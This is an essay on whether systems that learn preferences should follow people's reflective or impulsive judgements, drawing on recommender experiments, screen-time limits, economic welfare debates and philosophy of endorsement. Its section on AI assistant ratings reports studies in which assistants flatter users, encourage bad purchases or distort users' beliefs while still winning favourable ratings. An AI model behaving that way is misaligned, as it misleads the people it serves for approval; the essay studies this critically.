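Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, did give people the recommendations. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. From these answers they trained programs to predict both kinds of preference. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the articles, and each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten. It was the article they were predicted to want most, the one they were predicted to want most ideally, or a random one. The main comparison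 covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have been different articles:

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

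For example, the ideal program was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual program was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the scandal more but thought better of the tips and of the company that recommended them. This is the most direct evidence that learning from reflective judgements can benefit people by their own account, and it is strengthened by random assignment and predictions registered in advance.

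Participants had to read something, so the 40% who chose the article recommended for their ideals were choosing it over a random one from the set of ten. The other 60% preferred the random article, even though they rated the ideal recommendation as more helpful. Everyone then had to read the recommended article whatever they had chosen, so the later ratings include many people who would have skipped it. On a real platform, they could have left. If people who decline a recommendation gain nothing, the ideal article has to be worth 30% more to its readers than the tempting one to make up for being chosen less often.

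The experiment may also understate how much engagement a platform would lose. In the training data, the actual-preference program's picks scored only 4 points higher than the other program's on a 100-point scale of how much people actually wanted to read them. The ideal-preference program's picks scored 15 points higher on the ideal scale. A commercial platform is presumably much better at finding what people can't resist. Another limitation is that participants were asked immediately after reading whether they were better off. Someone who believes they ought to read about pensions may say that an article on pensions did them good, even if they never open a pension account.

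### Limits that people set themselves

A platform can also act on reflective judgements without inferring anything, by letting people decide in advance how much they will use it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe their 2020 experiment, in which 1,933 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some participants could use it to set daily time limits on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A new limit took effect the next day and blocked the app or browser it covered once the time ran out.

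Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of those offered the feature set one. Their use of these apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and the effect did not appear to fade. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Many people who took up the gym contracts that Carrera and colleagues studied seemed to have misjudged them, but these phone users had weeks to find out whether the limits were a nuisance. They kept using the limits, which makes it more likely that the limits matched what they wanted. The survey guided them through setting the limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had less effect without this help.

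From this experiment and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%, so a single limit for everyone would be a poor substitute for limits people choose. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), adds that people seemed partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the limits they choose may be too high.

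The benefits were small. Access to limits raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Paying another group to cut back reduced their use by 56 minutes a day for three weeks and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from better concentration, and neither intervention had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Kleinberg and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this experiment as evidence that people become happier when they disconnect.

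Allcott and colleagues also estimate the harm at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is about 28 cents per hour of excess use, at 48 excess minutes a day. People can spend far more time on their phones than they planned and lose little, because the extra minutes are still worth nearly as much to them as what they would have done instead. The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions, and the experiment predates the spread of short-video feeds, which may be harder to stop watching.

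### Judging a visit by what follows

Surveys and limits both ask something of the user. Return visits don't, and every platform already records them. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that observing behaviour over a longer period could shift algorithms from people's "wants" towards their "shoulds". Agarwal and colleagues, whose model separates the lasting influence of worthwhile sessions from the brief influence of gratifying ones, show how this could work:

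visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of [g × a × exp(−a × t) + u × b × exp(−b × t)]

Here t is the time since the past visit, g is the average number of extra visits that its gratification prompts, and u is the average number that its real value prompts. The influence of gratification fades at rate a, and the influence of real value fades at the slower rate b.

Suppose time is measured in days, a is 4 and b is 1. One session is purely gratifying and another purely worthwhile, and each prompts 0.3 extra visits on average. Within six hours, the gratifying session has prompted an average of 0.19 extra visits and the worthwhile one only 0.07. Two days after each session, the gratifying one has almost no further influence, while the worthwhile one is still adding visits at a rate of 0.04 a day. A platform that counted only same-day returns would favour the gratifying session, but one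 that fitted the whole curve could tell the two apart and recommend content with a high u.

The proof that this works requires that the two decay rates differ, that the platform has shown the person enough variety to reveal how they respond to each feature of the content, and that what it shows on each visit does not depend on when the person returned before. Most real feeds violate the last condition because they adapt to each user's history. In simulations with equal decay rates, the method could hardly separate the influences. When utility and engagement conflicted even slightly in the simulations, recommendations based on estimated utility achieved about twice as much utility as those based on engagement, but the simulated users followed the model's assumptions exactly.

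Even if the method separates a slow influence from a fast one, return visits reveal what a person values only if the slow one is the reflective process. The phone experiment gives a reason to doubt that it is. Six weeks after the payments for cutting back ended, the people who had received them still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Use therefore makes later use more likely for weeks, which Allcott and colleagues interpret as habit. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count an influence that lasts this long as utility. Some of it may be, since people can also learn to get more out of a service, but the method can't distinguish learning from habit.

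Return visits indicate reflective choice only if people decide whether to come back by considering how earlier visits went, and are free to stay away. The evidence is weaker when notifications prompt the visits or when all of someone's friends use the service. The measure can also miss real benefits, since someone who watches a good video on fixing a tap has no reason to come back until another tap leaks.

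### Ratings of AI assistants

People who rate an AI assistant's answer usually do so at once, before acting on it. Suppose someone asks whether a cheap laptop will run their design software. It won't, but an assistant that encourages them to buy it may get a better rating than one that tells them to keep looking. A developer who trains on these ratings will get a more encouraging assistant.

In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed having people rate an assistant's answers in hindsight. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so a language model simulates them. For example, a rater judging advice about software might first see that the software fails to start. Raters no longer have to predict the outcome, and the assistant's answer can distort such predictions. They tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Assistants trained on simulated hindsight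 served users better than those trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and with human participants.

In these tasks the person has a clear need, and the simulation corrects a false belief about whether a product meets it. Choosing what to simulate is harder when someone asks for help with an angry message to their sister. They may feel relieved that evening but miss her a month later. The rating could depend on how far ahead the developer chooses to look, much as the time frame affected which lottery prize the students chose.

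Real conversations show a similar gap between immediate and later judgements. In early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, give them value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common in those about personal matters such as relationships. Users rated conversations that could have these effects more favourably than others.

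Ratings fell below the average when users appeared to have acted on the assistant's judgement instead of their own, and some of these users said they should have trusted their instincts. But users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it kept giving good ratings. Later judgement helps only if the person has found out that something went wrong, which is an argument for showing raters the consequences as well as waiting before asking for ratings.

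Return visits would be a poor check on whether a system leaves people better off. In experiments with 1,604 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI assistants left users more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the assistant again.

### Too few answers, and flattering ones

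Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a small survey can reveal patterns that apply to everyone else. If 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and teenage athletes don't much mind, the pantry can treat the two groups differently without asking each customer. It will still be wrong about a 50-year-old who likes Doritos and doesn't regret eating them, so the group pattern is most useful as a reason to ask 50-year-olds before withholding Doritos from them.

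Collecting more answers doesn't help if people describe who they would like to be. A member of Anwar and colleagues' team joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, and returned it unwatched four months later. A service that learned from that order would have kept sending similar films.

Their own method uses both ratings and choices, and assumes that ratings depend more on an item's real value, and less on its temptation, than choices do. Suppose value has a weight of 0.7 in ratings and 0.3 in choices, with temptation making up the rest. A documentary with a value of 8 and a temptation of 1 then scores 5.9 in ratings and 3.1 in choices, and a platform that knows the weights can work out the original value and temptation from these two scores. But if the person adds a point to the rating because they like to think of themselves as someone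 who enjoys documentaries, the platform will estimate the value at 9.75. Combining the two signals has turned a 1-point error in the rating into a 1.75-point error in the estimate. Keeping ratings private would remove the motive to impress others, but people could still inflate ratings to suit their self-image.

An ideal that someone fails to act on may still be sincere. The researcher did eventually watch *Lawrence of Arabia*, on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. A platform could let users ask for more of one kind of content and less of another, as Khambatta and colleagues recommend, and see whether they keep the setting after living with the results. If someone restores the celebrity gossip after a week, they have either given a more informed answer than they gave in the survey or given in to temptation, and the platform would have to ask them which.

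## Should the reflective process have the last word on what a person values?

A person has to think about whether going back to celebrity gossip was a better choice or a lapse, so the answer comes from the reflective process, which is itself on one side of the disagreement. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser suggested that the reflective process might be the right one to answer. He was looking for an input for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

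Muehlhauser suggested that people who understood Dayan's three controllers might accept an extrapolation of the planner's preferences as "my values". They would dismiss habits and Pavlovian reactions as approximations that evolved because planning takes so much computation. He first wrote that people "would" accept the extrapolation, but changed this to "might" after publishing the post. He also agreed with a commenter that people would reject most of what the planner computes today as well. He hoped to keep what the planner would prefer after further reflection.

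### Reasons to defer

The planner adjusts when outcomes change, as when the rat's cheese is poisoned, while the habit's stored value takes longer to update. If both controllers serve the rat's goals, following the planner only means using newer information, and ignoring the habit loses nothing.

Deferring to the reflective process also gives a learner a single standard of welfare. The usual alternative in economics treats a time-inconsistent person as a succession of selves, each with its own ranking. In the gym example, the self at the counter prefers exercising and the self in the changing room prefers going home. Economists often judge changes that affect several people by the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. The criterion can't rank exercising against going home, because switching from either one to the other makes one of the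 selves worse off.

In 2016 Bernheim, who developed the hot-mode model with Rangel, described a further difficulty with treating a person as successive selves. No choice can change the past, so choices never show how today's self ranks yesterday's experiences. Some economists assume that each self is indifferent to past experiences, an assumption Bernheim calls arbitrary and probably false.

The convenience of a single standard is no reason to choose the planner's, because always siding with the person in the changing room would also give a single standard. Bernheim makes a similar point about quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies all later rewards by an extra factor, β. Suppose β is 0.5, and an evening of overtime has a value of −6 today and 8 later. In the moment, overtime is worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2, so the person goes home, whereas without β it would be worth 8 − 6 = 2.

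Economists usually call β a bias and conclude that the person should have stayed at work. Bernheim points out that the same formula could describe someone who is happiest living in the moment and overthinks decisions about the future. He cites the saying that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at the office, and wonders whether economists who favour the long-run standard are workaholics recommending their own way of life.

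### Love and friendship

Yudkowsky objected that the proposal was suspiciously convenient. In a comment correcting Muehlhauser's post, which had misquoted him, he said that keeping only the one part of the three with a coherent utility function would make the problem much easier, but that somebody would then object, "Ha ha! Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" He compared his suspicion to the trolley problem, in which saving several people from a runaway train means sacrificing one, and people want to believe there is another way to stop the train. He distrusted the proposal because it offered a similarly easy way out.

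Some commenters recognised the danger in themselves. One feared that the empathy and ethical inhibitions that had kept them from doing anything ugly might depend entirely on habit and Pavlovian reactions. Another reported that the part of their mind that does arithmetic seemed willing to kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that their reluctance to do so felt like avoidance of something unpleasant. The commenter called this weak evidence because it came from introspection, but if it is right, a machine that kept only the planner's output might lose that reluctance.

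One commenter asked where the planner's ultimate goals come from. In Dayan's account, the value of each outcome is an input to the planner's search. The value of cheese to the rat fell from 5 to −5 because it had made the rat ill, and the search could not have produced that number. A later commenter concluded that value originates outside the planner, in innate reactions, and that the planner only learns to predict what will lead to it. On this view, the planner has no values of its own to isolate.

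Values do seem to start that way, but the planner may have acquired them since, and deferring to it loses only the values it still lacks. A father's love for his daughter may have begun as an innate response to a baby's face. Twenty years later, her happiness is one of the outcomes he plans for, and a machine that could read his planner's ranking would find it there.

Another commenter replied that a method for maximising utility is not a utility function. Three planners could pursue the same set of goals, and a single planner could serve three different sets, just as someone can plan a birthday party and a heroin purchase with equal care. Conflicts also arise within a single kind of process. The commenter imagined throwing a steak onto wet tiles in front of a dog that had learned to fear them. People can likewise make careful plans for both a demanding career and a large family, and deferring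 to the planner doesn't determine which plan a machine should support.

### When deference and weighing disagree

A learner could instead treat the processes as parties whose interests all count. One commenter explained why the planner's figures alone might be misleading. Suppose everyone would agree that an outcome is worth at least 20, but the planner values it at 5 because a simpler process has always supplied the other 15. Natural selection acted on the behaviour that the processes produced together, so there was no selection pressure to correct the planner's low figure.

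For example, a person might be choosing how to spend an evening:

| Evening | Reflective value | Automatic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with an old friend | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Overtime | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Some overtime, then a drink with the friend | 10 | 9 | 19 |

A machine that defers to the reflective process recommends overtime, while one that gives both processes equal weight recommends dinner. If the automatic value counts for a fraction w of its full amount, overtime is best when w is below about 0.22, the compromise is best from there up to about 0.83, and dinner is best above that. Equal weighting doesn't always favour the impulse, since Peysakhovich's dieter still does better with the kale, which totals 1, than with the donut, which totals 0.

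The exchange rate between automatic and reflective value is hard to find. One point of each may not be worth the same, just as two people who rate their meals 8 out of 10 may not have enjoyed them equally. The machine could rescale each column so that the worst evening scores 0 and the best scores 1. Dinner and overtime then tie at 1, and the compromise wins with 1.31. With only two options, this rule would produce a tie whenever the processes disagreed, so it would not help when the choice is whether to smoke a cigarette.

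Adding the columns may also count the same thing twice. Another commenter replied that a planner that knows something about brains should be able to predict what the other systems will do. If the reflective value of dinner already includes how much the person will enjoy it, the total of 20 is too high. If the person has overlooked that enjoyment, a reminder might raise their reflective value to 20, and deference and weighing would then give the same result. A machine should therefore try the reminder before it looks for an exchange rate.

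It is also doubtful that decision processes have interests. Bernheim suspects that applying the Pareto criterion to a person's "selves" takes the metaphor too seriously. That seems right about habits, since nothing bad happens to a habit when a person stops acting on it. Resisting a craving can be painful, but the person feels the pain, not the craving. The person's enjoyment or discomfort is therefore what deserves weight, and the strength of an impulse is a poor measure of it. In the earlier example of a drug that distorts its own stored value, the pull settled at 5 while the pleasure was only 1.

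The planner can misjudge enjoyment too. A commenter worried that a world built from people's stated preferences might not be much fun, because some people get most of their fun from acting on instinct. Another described Kelly, who craves a pickle milkshake that she would find disgusting. A helper could tell her so, change her tastes, remove the craving, or let her drink one and find out. Letting her try it respects her choice and gives the planner better information, but it would be a bad way to handle a craving for heroin.

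One commenter preferred to combine the planner's preferences with the Pavlovian ones, perhaps by adding the Pavlovian targets to the planner's model as goals. That would leave out only the cached values. If those merely summarise past rewards, they contain no goals that the other two lack, so combining the two seems better than keeping the planner alone.

### A rational agent inside the person

Economists have their own version of the hidden utility function. They often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full information, attention, reasoning ability and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that the approach uses the shell to explain errors without giving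 any psychological account of the agent inside it.

In one experiment, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack study, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. Hunger affected their choices even a week ahead, which is a problem for the assumption that choices made in advance come from calm, consistent planning.

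Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the same feelings as an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't determine which is better, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Joe would then have no real preference between cake and fruit for a machine to infer.

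Reflection can also create a new preference. In one pair of gambles, the statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another pair, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these choices violate the theory of rational choice that Savage had developed. He rewrote all four gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and noticed that, within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. Looking only at the other 11, he preferred the safer gamble, so he reversed his second choice and said that he had corrected an error.

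Infante and colleagues accept that Savage could reasonably reverse his second choice, but see no reason to think his answer was the only correct one. Someone who felt surer about the second pair could have reversed the first choice instead. Muehlhauser's extrapolation has the same problem, because two equally careful extrapolations of one person might end with different values.

They also argue that the reflective process may not be able to direct a person's life by itself. Automatic processes evolved first, so they should be able to produce fairly successful behaviour without help. The reflective process came later and may mainly help them when they run into difficulty. If so, we should not expect it to contain a full set of preferences.

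This critique succeeds against the assumption that everyone has a complete and consistent ranking to uncover, but it doesn't show that people never make mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity. They also think that models with two processes may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. That case is close to the smoker who wants to stop, but not to Joe and his cake.

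### Bernheim's defence

Bernheim agrees that "true preferences" are probably a fiction. At any moment a person may be worried about money, pleased with the wine and bothered by a mosquito bite, without having any overall level of well-being. People add up these feelings only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights they use may depend on the situation. He still thinks economists can identify mistakes without knowing anyone's true preferences.

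Bernheim separates judgements about what people want for its own sake from judgements about how to get it. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and she would have picked the red box of apples if she had looked inside. Her choice was a mistake because she misunderstood her options and would have chosen differently if she had understood them. An observer can establish both facts without deciding whether apples are better than pears. Where a person's well-informed choices still conflict, Bernheim leaves the ranking open, as he and Rangel had proposed earlier. Suppose someone understood everything and still valued a mug at $3.12 in one setting and $7.12 in another. They would be better off with the mug than with $3, and better off with $8 than with the mug, but the mug would not be ranked against amounts between the two valuations.

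By this standard, regret doesn't establish that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may see things differently now, and siding with her later view would arbitrarily favour hindsight. If she says she forgot that the box contained pears, she has identified a misunderstanding. A learner that applied this rule to a smoker would have to find out what the smoker thought when they lit the cigarette, as well as whether they regret it. Bernheim accepts that addiction is a problem, because of the evidence that addictive drugs exaggerate the brain's forecast of reward. He treats this as a narrow exception that doesn't justify siding with long-run preferences in general.

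In a 2021 reply to critics, Sugden concedes that leaving conflicts open requires no inner rational agent, and that Norma's boxes are a fair example of a mistake. He objects to a harder case from an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues. Suppose Norman would pay $15 for an asset that returns $24 in 15 days, but only $12 for a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day for 15 days. Both return about $24. If Norman fails a test on compound interest, Bernheim treats the $12 as a mistake, and so counts refusing the second asset at $13 as a $2 loss to Norman.

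Sugden replies that a final sum and a rate of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. An untrained person probably doesn't work out the payment and then discount it, so the analyst is correcting a calculation the person never made. It would help to ask Norman what he expects to receive. If he says $19, the figure simple interest would give, he has a false belief about something he cares about, and Bernheim is right. If he has no figure in mind, Sugden's objection is much stronger.

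The experiment also suggests caution about helping people to reflect. Lessons on compound interest improved participants' knowledge and shifted their valuations in the expected direction, but didn't increase their overall welfare by Bernheim's measure. People responded to the motivational parts of the lessons rather than the substance, so they raised their valuations indiscriminately.

Others have tried to rescue a stronger notion of hidden preferences. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework against Sugden. As Sugden describes her view, a person's latent preferences are those they would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from what matters to them now. Sugden answers that what matters to them may depend on context as much as their choice of snack does. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ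 above?*, argues that economists can do without an inner agent if they understand rationality as a standard for how attitudes fit together rather than a description of how people reason. That seems a good answer to the complaint about missing psychology, but it doesn't settle which of his two choices Savage should give up.

Sugden would rather not reconstruct preferences. He compares economists to a financial adviser who can recommend a larger pension without knowing whether the client will spend it on cruises or stray dogs. A machine could similarly aim to give people more options. That works for pensions, but it doesn't settle which food to put at the front of a cafeteria counter or which food an automated pantry should reorder.

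### Endorsement

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different test, based on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. A "wanton" acts on whatever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one it is. For Frankfurt, a person's will is free when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by.

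The endorsement test does not depend on where a desire came from. Someone may rush to comfort a crying child without deliberating and be glad to be the kind of person who does. A strict dieter may plan every meal and wish they cared less about calories. Endorsement therefore supports the automatic process in the first case and opposes the reflective plan in the second. It also offers a reply to Yudkowsky's worry, since most people will still want to be moved by love and friendship even if these turn out to depend on habit and Pavlovian reactions.

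The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* compares Frankfurt's test with two others. Gary Watson asks whether an action makes sense in terms of the person's values, and Michael Bratman asks whether it conforms to their policies. A learner could use Bratman's test fairly easily, since people announce policies such as never smoking indoors. Watson's test is less useful because it requires knowing the person's values, which the learner is trying to find.

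All such tests face a regress. If a desire for a cigarette counts only when the person endorses it, the desire not to smoke seems to need an endorsement too, and so does that endorsement. *Autonomy, ethical*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a woman who was raised to believe that women should be subordinate to men and who, after careful thought, approves of her life. A learner that accepted her approval as final would help to keep her subordinate, but one that required her to approve of each approval would never reach a stopping point.

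According to *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment can end the regress, and later that the regress ends when a person is satisfied with their motives, meaning that they feel no "restlessness or resistance". The later answer seems better, because a commitment can be as arbitrary as the desire it backs. A learner can also look for restlessness, which a smoker shows by repeatedly making and breaking resolutions. But the subordinate woman may feel no restlessness, possibly because of her upbringing.

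### A habit, an impulse and a plan

These positions lead to different advice about three people. A smoker has a cigarette after every coffee and regrets it. A lawyer drops an evening of planned work whenever a friend calls in distress, and is glad to be that way. A saver cancels every holiday to stick to a savings plan, and wishes they were less bound by it.

| Position | Smoker's habit | Lawyer's impulse | Saver's plan |
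|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the planner | Help them quit | Hold the friend's calls until the work is done | Help them cancel the holiday |
| Correct misunderstandings only | Help if a false forecast drives the smoking | Put the calls through | Show them what they can afford, then leave it to them |
| Preserve options | Keep both cigarettes and treatment available | Put the calls through | Keep the holiday available |
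| Follow endorsement | Help them quit | Put the calls through | Help them relax the plan |
| Weigh the processes | Help, but count the discomfort of quitting | Depends on the exchange rate | Perhaps suggest a shorter holiday |

Most of the positions support helping the smoker, at least if Bernheim is right that cravings come from a false forecast. The main reason to defer to the planner here is that it is better informed. If the planner relied on a false belief, such as that one more cigarette will make quitting easier tomorrow, the same reason would count against deferring to it.

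Strict deference goes wrong in the lawyer's case because a machine that held the calls would protect the evening's plan but harm a friendship that the lawyer values on reflection. Defenders of deference can reply that a well-informed planner would take the friendship into account, and they are probably right. But the machine would then need to find out what the lawyer endorses, which it can't learn from the plan.

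The saver is the hardest to advise. This one admits wishing the plan had less hold on them, but many strict savers would defend their plans if asked, especially with a spreadsheet open. The process that made the plan would then be the one endorsing it. A learner could look for signs of restlessness, such as years of regret about missed holidays, or ask the saver again on the last day of a holiday. If the answers differed, Bernheim would leave the matter open, and Infante and colleagues would add that there may be no hidden answer to find.

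A learner that asks people what they value can't avoid giving reflection the last word, because answering takes reflection. But it can make sure a saver remembers what their last holiday was like before answering, and it can avoid treating their existing plan as the answer.
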